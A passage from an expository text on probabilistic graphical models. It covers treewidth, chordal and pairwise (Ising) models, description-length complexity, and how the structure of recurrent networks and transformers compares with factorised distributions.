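The tables rarely contain the probability a user wants. The student network, for example, has no entry for the overall chance of a strong letter. *Variable elimination* calculates this probability by removing the other variables one at a time. To remove a variable, we multiply all the factors that contain it and sum the product over the variable's values.

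We start with difficulty. Multiplying P(D) by P(G | I, D) and adding the results for easy and hard courses gives the chance of each grade for each level of intelligence. Removing intelligence in the same way gives the overall chances of an A, B or C, which are 36.2%, 28.8% and 35.0%. The table for the letter then gives:

0.362 × 0.9 + 0.288 × 0.6 + 0.350 × 0.01 = 0.502

The test score can be left out of the calculation, because its probabilities add up to one whatever the student's intelligence. No step involves more than three variables, whereas using the full table would mean adding up 24 cells.

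The order in which we eliminate variables can greatly affect the size of the tables we have to compute. A naive Bayes network with a binary class and 20 binary features is specified by only 41 numbers. Removing the features first is easy, because each one appears in a single factor with the class. But if we remove the class first, we have to multiply all the factors together, which produces a table of all 20 features with over a million cells.

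For some networks, every order creates large factors. *Treewidth* measures how large the factors must get even with the best order. To find it, we turn the network into an undirected graph by joining any two parents that share a child and dropping the direction of the arrows. The result is called the *moral graph* because it "marries" the parents. We then add edges until every cycle of four or more variables has a *chord*, an edge between two variables that are not neighbours in the cycle. A *clique* is a set of variables that are all joined to each other. We choose the added edges to make the largest clique as small as possible, and the treewidth is the size of that clique minus one.

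An example from Koller and Friedman shows where the extra edges come from. Four students do their homework in pairs, and a misconception about the course can spread between partners. Alice works with Bob, Bob with Charles, Charles with Debbie, and Debbie with Alice, so the pairs form a cycle. Removing Alice multiplies her factor with Bob by her factor with Debbie, which creates a new factor for Bob and Debbie, who don't work together. This factor adds a chord to the cycle and produces cliques of three, so the treewidth is 2, even though all the original factors were pairs. A tree has treewidth 1, and the student network has treewidth 2 because the grade has two parents.

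Exact calculation can require large tables even if each variable has few neighbours. In a 30 by 30 square grid where each variable is joined only to those next to it, no clique has more than two members. But the grid's treewidth is 30, so with binary variables the largest table in the calculation has 2³¹ cells, or about two billion. Srebro (2003), in *Maximum likelihood bounded tree-width Markov networks*, points out that small cliques keep the number of parameters low but do not guarantee that calculations with the model are practical. The computation required by the standard exact methods grows exponentially with the treewidth. Exact inference in general is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody has found a method that is efficient in every case and most computer scientists believe none exists.

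This shows a weakness of measuring a model by the size and number of its factors. A network of small tables can fail Lipton's test of simulatability if its treewidth is high, because the intermediate results are much larger than any table in the model.

Treewidth ignores how strong the dependencies are. Beygelzimer and Rish point out that two nearly identical distributions can therefore have very different treewidths, because a few weak dependencies may add many edges but barely change the probabilities. They propose an *effective treewidth*, the smallest treewidth at which a model can approximate the distribution to a chosen accuracy. The student network has an effective treewidth of 1 if an error of 0.04 bits is acceptable, since that is the error of its Chow–Liu tree.

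### Chordal models

If the graph already has a chord in every cycle of four or more variables, no extra edges are necessary. A model with such a graph is a *chordal model*, which statisticians call a "decomposable model". Its joint distribution is the product of the distributions of its cliques, divided by the distributions of the variables that neighbouring cliques share. For the student network, after joining the two parents of the grade, this gives:

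P(I, D, G, S, L) = P(I, D, G) · P(I, S) · P(G, L) / [P(I) · P(G)]

Each term is a table of frequencies for two or three variables, so someone could fill it in by counting students. But intelligence and difficulty now have an edge between them, so the graph no longer shows that they are independent, and the chordal model has 16 free numbers instead of 15.

Chordal models extend Chow–Liu trees, since a tree is a chordal model with cliques of two. An algorithm that finds the best model with cliques of three would be useful, because such a model could represent the grade and both of its parents. However, Srebro proved that finding the best model is NP-hard even at this size (treewidth two).

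Part of the difficulty is that larger cliques can have negative weights. As in a tree, the error is a constant minus a sum of weights, but the sum now runs over larger cliques as well as pairs. In Srebro's example, the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, the two edges already capture all the dependence. Adding an edge between X₁ and X₃ would count some of that dependence again, so the weight of the three variables together has to be negative to cancel it. An algorithm therefore can't simply pick the largest weights one by one.

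Practical methods therefore find a good model but don't guarantee the best one. Pérez and colleagues start with a Chow–Liu tree and enlarge its cliques one variable at a time, up to a chosen limit. Their method remains fast with many variables.

### How large are real networks?

Pathfinder, an expert system for diagnosing lymph node diseases, covered more than 60 diseases and about 100 features that a pathologist might observe, according to Koller and Friedman. An earlier version used naive Bayes, and the fourth version used a full Bayesian network with dependencies between the features. The network's diagnosis matched an expert pathologist's in 50 of 53 cases, compared with 47 for naive Bayes.

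*Decomposition for Bayesian Networks* (Heng, Hu and Sun, 2026) uses the Pathfinder graph in its experiments. The graph has 109 variables and 195 arrows, fewer than two arrows per variable. Even if every variable were binary, a full table would have about 6 × 10³² cells. The fourth version of Pathfinder had around 75,000 parameters, which is still far more than anyone could read. To make the task manageable, the designers had the expert compare similar diseases, so that the same number could be used in several places. This left fewer than 14,000 distinct numbers, which took about 40 hours to specify, in addition to 35 hours for the structure.

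Small factors also helped the designers find mistakes. In an early version, the expert had given some findings a probability of zero for diseases in which they were rare but possible. A single such finding then ruled out the correct disease, however strongly the other evidence supported it. The designers could correct this error in the table for that finding.

Heng and colleagues also estimated the treewidth of six standard test networks. The estimates range from 3 for the smallest network (20 variables) to 10 or 11 for the largest (441 variables). Alarm, a well-known network for monitoring patients, has an estimated treewidth of 4. Treewidths this low make exact calculation practical, because a clique of 11 binary variables has a table of only 2,048 cells.

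### Splitting a network into smaller ones

Low treewidth also suggests that a user could answer many questions with only part of a network. But removing variables can change what the remaining graph means. For example, deleting intelligence from the student network leaves no arrow between the test score and the remaining variables, so the graph wrongly implies that the score is independent of the grade.

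Heng and colleagues show where it is safe to cut. The variables along the cut have to d-separate the two sides, and leaving out the rest of the network must not create any dependency between them that their own arrows fail to show. If S is the set of variables along the cut, and A and B are the two sides, then:

P(A, B, S) = P(A, S) · P(B, S) / P(S)

This resembles the formula for chordal models, but each part remains a Bayesian network with its original arrows. The student network splits at intelligence and at the grade into three parts: intelligence with the test score, the grade with its parents (intelligence and difficulty), and the grade with the letter. The second part still shows that intelligence and difficulty are independent.

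The method answers a question by discarding parts at the edge of the network that don't affect the answer. In the six test networks, over 90% of the parts contained less than a tenth of the variables. Heng and colleagues timed the method on the Pathfinder graph, using random binary probabilities instead of the expert's. For questions about two variables, it was about 13 times as fast as the standard exact method, which works with the whole network. For questions about 25 variables, the two methods were almost equally fast, because little of the network could be discarded. Heng and colleagues also note that the method works less well on dense networks, which have fewer places to cut.

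## Is a distribution built from pairwise dependencies always simple?

The Chow–Liu tree of the student network has only two-variable factors, and it is easy both to read and to query. But people use "pairwise" for three different properties, which don't all bring the same advantages:

- *Pairwise edges*: every edge in a graph joins two variables, but the factors can be larger, like the grade's factor in the student network.
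- *Pairwise factors*: the distribution is a product of terms with at most two variables each. The four students who do their homework in pairs are an example.
- *A tree*: the factors are pairwise and the edges form no loops.

A tree-structured distribution over 100 binary variables needs 199 numbers, and exact calculation with it is fast. A model with pairwise factors can also connect every pair of variables. It then needs 5,050 numbers, which is still manageable, but its treewidth is 99, so exact calculation can require a table with 2¹⁰⁰ cells.

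### The Hammersley–Clifford theorem

An *undirected graphical model* uses a graph without arrows. If two variables have no edge between them, they are conditionally independent given all the others. Alice and Charles never work together, so once we know whether Bob and Debbie have the misconception, learning whether Alice has it doesn't help us predict whether Charles does.

Such a model factorises according to its graph if it is a product of one factor for each clique that no other variable could join. With A, B, C and D for the four students, this means:

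P(A, B, C, D) = (1/Z) · φ₁(A, B) · φ₂(B, C) · φ₃(C, D) · φ₄(D, A)

The factors can be any non-negative functions, so, unlike the tables of a Bayesian network, they are not probabilities. The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z directly means summing over all 16 combinations.

A distribution that factorises this way always has the independences in the graph. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Undirected Graphical Models* give the converse, the *Hammersley–Clifford theorem*, which states that a distribution with these independences also factorises according to the graph, provided that every combination of values has a probability above zero.

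The condition is necessary. Suppose three variables are copies of the same coin toss. Once we know one copy, the other two are certain, so neither carries further information about the other. Every pair is therefore conditionally independent given the third variable, so a graph with no edges fits this definition. But such a graph has only one-variable factors, which would make the three copies independent.

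The theorem doesn't guarantee pairwise factors either. Three variables that are all joined to each other form one clique, and its factor can involve all three. The graph alone doesn't determine whether that factor splits further into pairs.

In the student network, intelligence, difficulty and grade form such a triangle once we join the grade's parents. Their joint distribution doesn't split exactly into three pairwise factors, but the best approximation that does has an error of only about 0.001 bits, compared with 0.04 bits for the Chow–Liu tree. Unlike the tree, it can also represent explaining away. For a student with a B, it gives a 9% chance of high intelligence in an easy course and 31% in a hard one, close to the correct figures of 8% and 34%.

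### The pairwise model written out

For binary variables, physicists code the two values as +1 and −1 and write the pairwise model as:

P(s₁, …, sₙ) = (1/Z) · exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

This is the *Ising model*, which originally described magnets. The number hᵢ pushes variable i towards one of its values, and the *coupling* Jᵢⱼ makes variables i and j tend to agree if it is positive and to differ if negative.

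Many distributions can share the same averages for single variables and pairs. The Ising model has the highest *entropy* among them, which is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. In this sense, it adds no structure beyond what these averages require.

Fitting the model is harder than fitting a tree. The homework cycle is not chordal, so we can't calculate its factors just by counting cases, and the Oxford notes use *iterative proportional fitting* instead. It starts with a uniform distribution and rescales it to match the data for one pair of partners. It then does the same for the next pair, which slightly spoils the previous match, and repeats the cycle until the numbers settle.

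### Parity: no dependence in any pair

Some distributions have a strong dependence that doesn't show up in any pair of variables. For example, A and B could be the results of two fair coin tosses, and C could be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. C is then the *exclusive-or* (XOR) of A and B.

| A | B | C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
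| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Any two columns contain each of the four possible combinations once, so every pair of variables is independent, yet any two variables determine the third. Three independent fair coin flips have 3 bits of entropy and these variables have only 2, so the total dependence among them is 1 bit.

A pairwise model misses the dependence among A, B and C entirely. The table for each pair looks just like the table for two independent coins, so the best pairwise model is uniform over all eight combinations and gives half of its probability to combinations that never occur. The best additive regression for predicting C from A and B has coefficients of zero, so it predicts a 50% chance every time. Adding an interaction term for A and B would solve the problem. But if the outcome depends on the parity of three coins, meaning whether the number of heads is odd or even, even a regression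 with every pairwise interaction predicts 50% every time.

Schneidman, Still and colleagues (2003), in *Network information and connected correlations*, give a general way to divide dependence by order. They find the highest entropy compatible with the tables for single variables, then with the tables for pairs, then for triples, and so on. The drop in entropy at each step is the contribution of that order. For two fair inputs and a third variable that follows a logical rule, the contributions in bits are:

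| Rule | Total dependence | From pairs | From the triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| OR | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only one joint distribution fits the pairwise tables for AND, which may be surprising, since both inputs have to be 1 for the output to be 1. The tables show that the output is never 1 when either input is 0, and that it is 1 as often as both inputs are.

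Parity becomes harder for pairwise models to represent as the number of variables grows. Beygelzimer and Rish, in *Approximability of Probability Distributions*, consider *n* binary variables that are random except that the number of ones is always odd. Any Bayesian network whose moral graph lacks even one edge has an error of exactly one bit, the same as a network with no edges. This is because the variables in any group of fewer than *n* are fully independent of each other.

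They also describe the opposite case, with 19 fair coins and a twentieth variable that is certain to be 1 if all the coins are 1 and otherwise has a 50% chance of being 1. An exact network again needs every edge, but treating all 20 variables as independent gives an error of only about two millionths of a bit. If that error is acceptable, the effective treewidth is zero.

Parity also shows that this measure can rate a simple distribution as complex. The joint distribution of the 20 variables doesn't split into factors at all, although one short sentence describes it completely.

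### Measuring complexity by description length

Information theorists have a measure that is closer to the length of a description. Imagine sending a dataset to someone by first sending the best parameters of a model and then the data, encoded with that model. The *stochastic complexity* of the model is the number of bits that the parameters take. With K parameters and N data points, it is approximately:

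(K/2) · log₂(N/2π) + c

The first term counts the parameters. More data justify specifying each parameter more precisely, so each one takes more bits as N grows. The second term, c, reflects how wide a range of datasets the model can fit, and depends on how its parameters constrain each other.

Suppose a model has the terms s₁, s₂ and their product s₁s₂. If s₁ and s₂ are almost always +1, their product must be too, so the averages of the three terms can't vary freely. For this model, c is 3.3 bits. A model with the terms s₁, s₂ and s₃ also has three parameters, but the averages of its terms can take any values between −1 and 1, and c is 5.0 bits.

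Beretta and colleagues, in *The Stochastic complexity of spin models*, use this measure to compare models with interactions of any order. They find that complexity depends on how the interactions are arranged, not on how many variables each one involves. Their argument relies on re-encoding the data. In the XOR example, if 0 is coded as +1 and 1 as −1, the product of A, B and C is always +1. Replacing C with this product loses no information, because A, B and the product determine C. The new variables are two fair coins and a constant, so their joint distribution splits into one-variable factors.

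If re-encoding the data preserves all their information, a model and its re-encoded version must be equally complex. Such re-encodings can turn pairwise interactions into interactions of any order, so pairwise interactions can't be inherently simpler than higher-order ones.

Among models with the same number of parameters, the simplest concentrate their interactions on as few variables as possible. A full table for three variables has seven parameters and a c of 4.0 bits. Seven independent coins, each with its own bias, also have seven parameters, but a c of 11.6 bits. With 1,000 data points, the first term adds 25.6 bits to both.

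This ranking differs from the one based on joint distributions, which treats independent coins as the simplest case, because the two methods measure different things. Seven biased coins can match a wider range of datasets than one small table can, but each coin is easier to understand. Similarly, re-encoding C as a product of three variables doesn't change the description length, but a reader may have no idea what the product means. For example, a teacher can judge how likely a student is to get a strong letter, but not how likely it is that an odd number of three facts about the student are true.

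Pairwise models with an interaction between every two variables are complex because their interactions spread over all the variables. Beretta and colleagues calculated the complexity of every model with four variables. In the model with all six pairs, replacing one pair with an interaction among three variables made the model simpler. For larger models, the link between complexity and the arrangement of interactions is a conjecture. The value of c matters mainly when data are scarce, because the first term dominates once there are many more data points than parameters.

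### Minimally complex models

This work has produced a practical family of models, which de Mulatier, Mazza and Marsili (2021) call *minimally complex* in *Statistical Inference of Minimally Complex Models*. Such a model divides the variables, or products of them, into independent groups and gives each group a full probability table. A check of all models with up to four variables confirmed that these are the simplest for their size, but nobody has proved it in general.

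Fitting one of these models requires only counting, so a computer can compare huge numbers of them. The method first looks for the most predictable products of variables, then tries different ways of grouping them.

For the votes of nine US Supreme Court justices in 895 cases, the search covered products of any number of votes. Eight of the nine products selected were pairs, each recording whether two justices agreed, and the ninth was Clarence Thomas's own vote. Treated as independent, these nine terms captured over 80% of the information in the fully connected pairwise model, which has 45 parameters. The best grouping split the terms into three sets, with 39 parameters in total. One set contained only the agreement between Thomas and Antonin Scalia, another contained agreements among the liberal justices, and the third covered the centre and the conservatives.

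Other datasets were harder. De Mulatier and colleagues had about a million people's answers to a 50-question personality test designed to measure five separate traits. The method found five groups of questions, but one of them mixed conscientiousness with openness. Grouping the questions by their intended traits scored better, so the search had missed a better model. For images of handwritten digits, reduced to 121 black-and-white pixels, the best model had 15 groups and many interactions of more than two variables. As the number of groups grew, the models' images looked less like digits.

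### Recordings from the retina

The best-known evidence that pairwise dependencies can be enough to describe a joint distribution comes from neuroscience. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 nerve cells in a salamander's retina while it was shown films of natural scenes. They divided time into 20-millisecond windows and noted which cells fired in each.

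Most pairs of cells were weakly correlated, with 90% of the correlations between −0.02 and 0.1, but the cells were far from independent as a group. Ten of the 40 fired in the same window several times a minute, which would have happened about once every three weeks if the cells had been independent.

Ten cells have 1,024 possible firing patterns, and the pairwise model describes their distribution with 55 parameters. Across 250 groups of ten cells, it captured about 90% of the total dependence. Results were similar for guinea pig retinas, and the model captured over 95% in a culture of cortical neurons. Many weak pairwise dependencies together produced a strong collective effect.

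Each coupling is still hard to interpret without considering the rest of the network. In one group of ten cells, two had almost no coupling (−0.02) but a correlation of 0.11, because both had strong couplings to a third cell. In another case, two cells had a coupling of 0.13 but almost no correlation, because their links through a third cell had the opposite effect. About 40% of all triangles of cells contained a conflict of this kind.

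### How far the retina result generalises

The pairwise model may have looked better than it is because it was tested on small groups of cells. *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems* (Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham, 2008) shows that below a certain group size, a good pairwise fit does not predict how well the model will fit larger systems. Most of the neural data studied by then came from groups below that size. In the salamander recordings, each cell fired in only about 0.6% to 9% of the windows. In a group of ten such cells, three rarely fire together, so interactions among three have little effect on the fit.

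Later studies disagree about larger groups. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) describes pairwise models as extremely successful for many populations of around 100 neurons. But *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) concludes that they fail systematically as populations grow, and that a good fit then requires more information, such as how often a given number of cells fire at once. Hegade (2026), in *Higher-order interactions renormalize the thermodynamic signature of neural population codes*, likewise notes that modelling about 100 retinal cells responding to natural scenes requires interactions beyond pairs.

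The number of parameters also becomes a problem, since a fully connected pairwise model of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million. One solution is to keep only the most informative correlations, as *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops* (2024) does for 45 recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. Higher-order interactions are even harder to estimate, because the data required grow exponentially with the order. Researchers may therefore prefer pairwise models partly because they can't test the alternatives.

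Even an excellent fit doesn't prove that the underlying system is pairwise. Merchan and Nemenman (2015), in *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models*, built random networks with strong higher-order interactions and found that pairwise models approximated them surprisingly well. Beretta and colleagues suspect this is because fully connected pairwise models are flexible enough to fit many kinds of data. They propose a fairer test that compares a pairwise model with re-encoded versions of itself. All the versions have the same number of parameters and the same complexity, so if the pairwise model fits best, flexibility can't be the explanation.

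A related problem arises when researchers want to know how a single neuron combines its inputs. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) reports that direct dependencies predict more complex dependencies across several species. *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity* (2026) argues that such models are useful descriptions but should not be treated as mechanisms. The fit, like the weights in a regression, depends on the distribution of the inputs, P(X), as well as on the neuron's response to them, P(Y | X). A strong interaction between two inputs therefore barely affects the joint distribution if they are rarely active together.

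### An argument from physics

Theory also gives a reason to expect low-order dependencies in nature. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, point out that in physics the logarithm of a probability is often a polynomial of degree two to four, so each term multiplies at most four quantities. The normal distribution, which approximates many measurements, has degree two and is therefore pairwise.

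Two other properties reduce the number of parameters further. Things usually affect only their immediate surroundings, and the same laws apply everywhere. Lin and colleagues give the example of a microphone that measures air pressure at *n* successive moments. For 1,000 moments, a model of degree two has 501,501 parameters. If only neighbouring moments interact directly, about 2,000 parameters remain. If the same rule also holds at every moment, only three remain.

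This argument supports dependencies of low order, which need not be pairwise, since a term of degree four can involve four variables. It also applies only to the right variables. Lin and colleagues concede that leaving out some variables of a simple system, or observing only functions of them, usually makes the distribution complicated. Schneidman and colleagues had already given a small example in 2003. They hid one variable that controlled the pairwise interactions among three others, and the three visible variables then had a dependence that pairs could not explain. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) reports that, in recordings from the human cortex, pairwise models that leave out the inhibitory neurons greatly overestimate how often the excitatory ones fire together.

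Images and text also capture only part of what produced them. A photograph records light but not the objects that reflected it, and a sentence leaves out most of what its writer knew. Lin and colleagues expect drawings, text and music to have distributions more complex than those of simple physical systems but far simpler than those of random data.

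## Why do recurrent networks and transformers lack a short factorisation over their inputs?

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works with *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe GPT-2, an early OpenAI transformer whose sizes are public. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and its *context*, the stretch of text it can use for a prediction, has 1,024. Like most language models, GPT-2 applies the chain rule to the tokens in reading order:

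P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Models of this form are *autoregressive*. As before, the chain rule alone does not simplify the joint distribution. The Bayesian network for a text of 1,024 tokens has an arrow from each token to every later one, which makes 523,776 arrows and gives the last token 1,023 parents. No arrow is missing, so the Markov property does not shorten any factor.

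A Bayesian network's graph guarantees some independence between its variables, but nothing in a transformer's design guarantees any between tokens. A transformer trained on coin tosses could still learn that the tosses are independent. Language models differ in how much of the history they keep, which determines how large their factors are.

### Four ways to handle the history

An *n-gram model* predicts each token from only the last few. A trigram model uses the previous two, so every factor has three variables. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, two-token histories. Each has 50,256 free probabilities, for a total of about 127 trillion. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, which is fewer than the number of two-token histories.

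Two tokens of context are too few to produce sensible text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a sentence generated by a trigram model of Jane Austen's writing that includes the words "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Most groups of three words in it are plausible, but the sentence makes no sense. Longer histories also improve predictions. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on sentences whose last word people can guess only with at least 50 tokens of context. Earlier models got 19% right, while GPT-2 got 53%, or 63% with a filter that ruled out common function words.

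Short histories still account for many of a transformer's predictions. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built prediction rules from n-gram counts in the training data. Their top prediction for the next token matched a transformer's in 79% of cases on a collection of simple stories and 68% on Wikipedia. These figures cover only the top prediction, and two models with the same top prediction can give different probabilities to all the other tokens.

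A *hidden Markov model* summarises the history in one hidden state with a fixed number of possible values. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) defines it by the probabilities of the first state, of moving from each state to the next, and of the tokens each state produces. With 100 states and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about 5 million numbers. The graph is a tree because each state's only parent is the previous state and each token's only parent is the state that produces it.

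However, the state is a latent variable, and the distribution over the tokens alone does not factorise in the same way. Suppose a text contains only the words "loan" and "water", and its topic is either money or rivers, with equal probability at the start. The topic stays the same from one word to the next 90% of the time, and 80% of words match the topic. The probability that the next word is "loan" is 70% after "loan loan" and 54% after "water loan". The older word still affects the prediction because it is evidence about the topic, and no fixed number of recent words makes the earlier ones irrelevant.

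A *recurrent network* uses a vector of numbers instead of a single state. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the update as hₜ = g(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), where g computes the new vector hₜ from the current token xₜ and the old vector hₜ₋₁. The network then calculates its prediction from hₜ. A vector of 128 numbers with 64 bits each can take 2⁸¹⁹² values.

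A *transformer* keeps a separate vector for every token in its context and can use all of them for each prediction.

| Model | What it keeps of the history | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram model | Last two tokens | 2.5 billion |
| Hidden Markov model | One of 100 states | 100 |
| Recurrent network | 128 numbers of 64 bits | about 10²⁴⁶⁶ |
| Transformer (GPT-2) | Up to 1,024 tokens | about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ |

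A small summary limits how strongly the beginning of a text can affect the end. In a hidden Markov model, the two halves of a text are independent given the state between them, so their mutual information cannot exceed the size of that state in bits. The limit is 6.6 bits for 100 states and 8,192 bits for the recurrent network's vector. According to *L²M* (2025), the mutual information between parts of real texts grows as a power of their length, and a model's memory must grow at least as fast to capture all of it. A transformer's memory grows with every token until the context is full, while a recurrent network's stays the same size. The long memory that helps a model predict text therefore also makes its factors larger.

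### Is a transformer a Markov chain?

A *Markov chain* is a sequence of states in which each state depends only on the one before. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that every autoregressive model with a finite context is a Markov chain. This seems to contradict the claim that transformers lack the advantages of the Markov property.

The proof treats the entire context as a single state. In the paper's small example, the vocabulary consists of 0 and 1, and the context holds up to three digits, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. From 01, the chain can move to 010 or 011. The context 011 is full, so the model deletes its first digit before adding another, and the chain moves to 110 or 111. Every state has two possible successors, so 28 of the 196 entries in the 14 × 14 transition table are above zero.

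Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer on a sequence of digits, each of which depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even or odd. They could obtain the full table by running the model on all 14 contexts. For GPT-3, the table has about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries. GPT-3's training data contained only about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so almost every row describes a context that never occurred in that data.

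The equivalence is correct, and each of the chain's factors involves only two variables, a state and the next state. But any distribution has small factors if we combine enough variables into one. For example, the student network becomes a single factor with one variable if we treat each of its 48 combinations as a value of that variable. When the variables are tokens, GPT-2's factors have up to 1,025 variables, the context and the next token. They exclude only tokens that have already left the context.

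A recurrent network is also Markov in its hidden state, because the current vector contains everything the network will use from the past. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that a network with D hidden numbers of *k* bits each is equivalent to a machine with 2ᵏᴰ states. A hidden Markov model with a hundred states has the same chain structure, but its factors are small tables. For the vector of 128 numbers, at 64 bits each, every table would need about 10²⁴⁶⁶ rows. If we leave out the vector and look only at the tokens, each prediction is a function of all the earlier tokens.

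GPT-2 also computes the rows of its table instead of storing them. It can compute any row from 1.5 billion parameters, much as a logistic regression computes a table of outcomes from a few coefficients. The model is therefore far shorter than the table, but its formula does not split into a separate term for each token, unlike the regression's log-odds, which have a separate term for each input.

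### Inside one attention layer

The central part of a transformer is the *attention* layer, which moves information between positions. It begins with pairwise comparisons. From each token's vector, the layer calculates three new ones: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. For position *i*, it then does the following:

1. It multiplies the query of position *i* with the key of each position *j* to get a score, qᵢ · kⱼ.
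2. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, using the *softmax* function: αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ).
3. It averages the value vectors with these weights: sᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ.
4. It adds the result, after a linear transformation, to the vector of position *i*. A *feed-forward layer*, a small neural network that works on one position at a time, then transforms the sum.

In GPT-2, position *i* can use only itself and earlier positions. Each attention score in the first layer depends on just two tokens, but the softmax denominator includes the scores of every available position, so changing one token changes the weights of all the others. Logistic regression has a similar normalising term, log(1 + exp(s)), but it cancels out of the log-odds, whereas the softmax denominator remains in the layer's output.

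Suppose a layer calculates the log-odds that a film review is positive. The word "film" has a value of 0 and an unnormalised weight of 1, while "great", "funny" and "moving" each have a value of 2 and an unnormalised weight of 3.

| Words in the review | Log-odds | If the effects simply added up |
|---|---|---|
| "film" | 0 | 0 |
| "film" and one positive word | 6/4 = 1.50 | 1.50 |
| "film" and two positive words | 12/7 = 1.71 | 3.00 |
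| "film" and all three | 18/10 = 1.80 | 4.50 |

Any two positive words have an interaction of 1.71 − 3.00 = −1.29. For the review with all three words, the single effects and pairwise interactions add up to log-odds of 0.64. The true figure is 1.80, so there is also a three-way interaction of 1.16. A longer review would have higher-order interactions, even though the layer compares only two positions at a time.

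The feed-forward layer adds interactions because it is a nonlinear function of a vector that already combines many tokens. The next attention layer computes its queries and keys from these combined vectors, so even a single attention score can depend on many tokens. More layers can raise the order of the interactions further.

### Why transformers do not add up token weights

An additive model of a text gives each token a weight and sums the weights to get the log-odds, as naive Bayes does. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer cannot match such a model on every text up to a given length, even if a token's weight can depend on its position.

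The proof uses a text that repeats one token, so all the value vectors are the same. Because the attention weights sum to one, the weighted average of these vectors is that same vector, however long the text is. In the film example, the reviews "great" and "great great great" both have log-odds of 2, whereas an additive model would give them 2 and 6. The same argument works for a stack of layers, because the first layer outputs the same vector at every position.

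The theorem excludes models that are constant or depend only on the first token. It also requires the match to hold for texts of different lengths, because if every text had ten tokens, a layer could weight them equally and multiply the average by ten to get the sum. The proof leaves out *positional embeddings*, the numbers that real transformers add to each token's vector to mark its place.

Leemann and colleagues probably overstate their case when they argue that positional embeddings make little practical difference. They reason that the feed-forward layer would have to undo the softmax for an enormous number of possible texts. But position information can reveal a text's length, and equal attention weights give the average, so the layer would only need to multiply the two. A feed-forward layer can approximate that product, so the theorem does not rule out additive behaviour in real transformers.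 The remaining question is whether training produces it.

Leemann and colleagues trained three standard transformers, BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on data from an additive model, and none of them learned it. They generated texts of about 15 words from a ten-word vocabulary, gave each word a known weight between −1.5 and 1.5, and drew the labels from the additive model with these weights. All three transformers had positional embeddings. On texts that repeated the word "perfect", the correct log-odds rise linearly with each repetition, but the transformers' outputs were almost constant. Extra layers did not help. Ordinary feed-forward networks reproduced the linear rise well.

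A text that repeats one word is unlike nearly all the training texts, so this test alone might only show that transformers extrapolate badly. But additive models also failed to reproduce the transformers' outputs on the synthetic dataset, which suggests a more general mismatch between the two kinds of model.

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which works like the film example. It gives each token a value and an importance, then averages the values using a softmax of the importances as weights. SLALOM described the transformers' outputs well on the synthetic data, while an additive model with 15 times as many parameters did not. The researchers also removed up to ten random words at a time from real reviews and predicted how the transformer's output would change. SLALOM's error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's.

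SLALOM only approximates the transformer but, like parity, it shows why factorisation is an incomplete guide to complexity. Its log-odds contain interactions of every order, yet two numbers per token describe it completely.

### Finding pairs and finding triples

An attention layer's output can depend on three tokens jointly, but the layer can't necessarily compute every relation among three tokens. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, show the difference with two tasks on lists of whole numbers. In the pair task, the model reports for each number whether adding some number from the list gives a multiple of M. In the triple task, it reports whether adding some two numbers from the list does. If M is 10, the list 1, 3, 6 contains a matching triple but no matching pair.

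A single *attention head* (one set of queries, keys and values) can solve the pair task with a small vector per token. For the triple task, either the vector size or the number of heads in a single layer must grow as a power of the list's length. Attention that scores three positions at once can solve the triple task efficiently, but *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) points out that computing it is a major bottleneck.

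*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* also states that attention cannot capture correlations among three words, which goes further than the theorem. The proof covers one layer, and Sanford and colleagues only conjecture that deeper transformers have the same difficulty. They also suspect that language rarely requires a pure triple search. For instance, a transformer may be able to connect a subject, verb and object by matching pairs and using clues in the vectors, such as a word's grammatical role. They prove that a standard transformer can efficiently solve modified versions of the triple task that include such clues.

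### The same task can need very different sizes

Transformers and recurrent networks keep the history in different forms, so a task that a small model of one kind can do can require a large model of the other. Bhattamishra and colleagues compare how large each has to be as the input length N grows.

| Task | A small model is enough | Size must grow in proportion to N |
|---|---|---|
| Report the token at a given position | One-layer transformer | Recurrent network |
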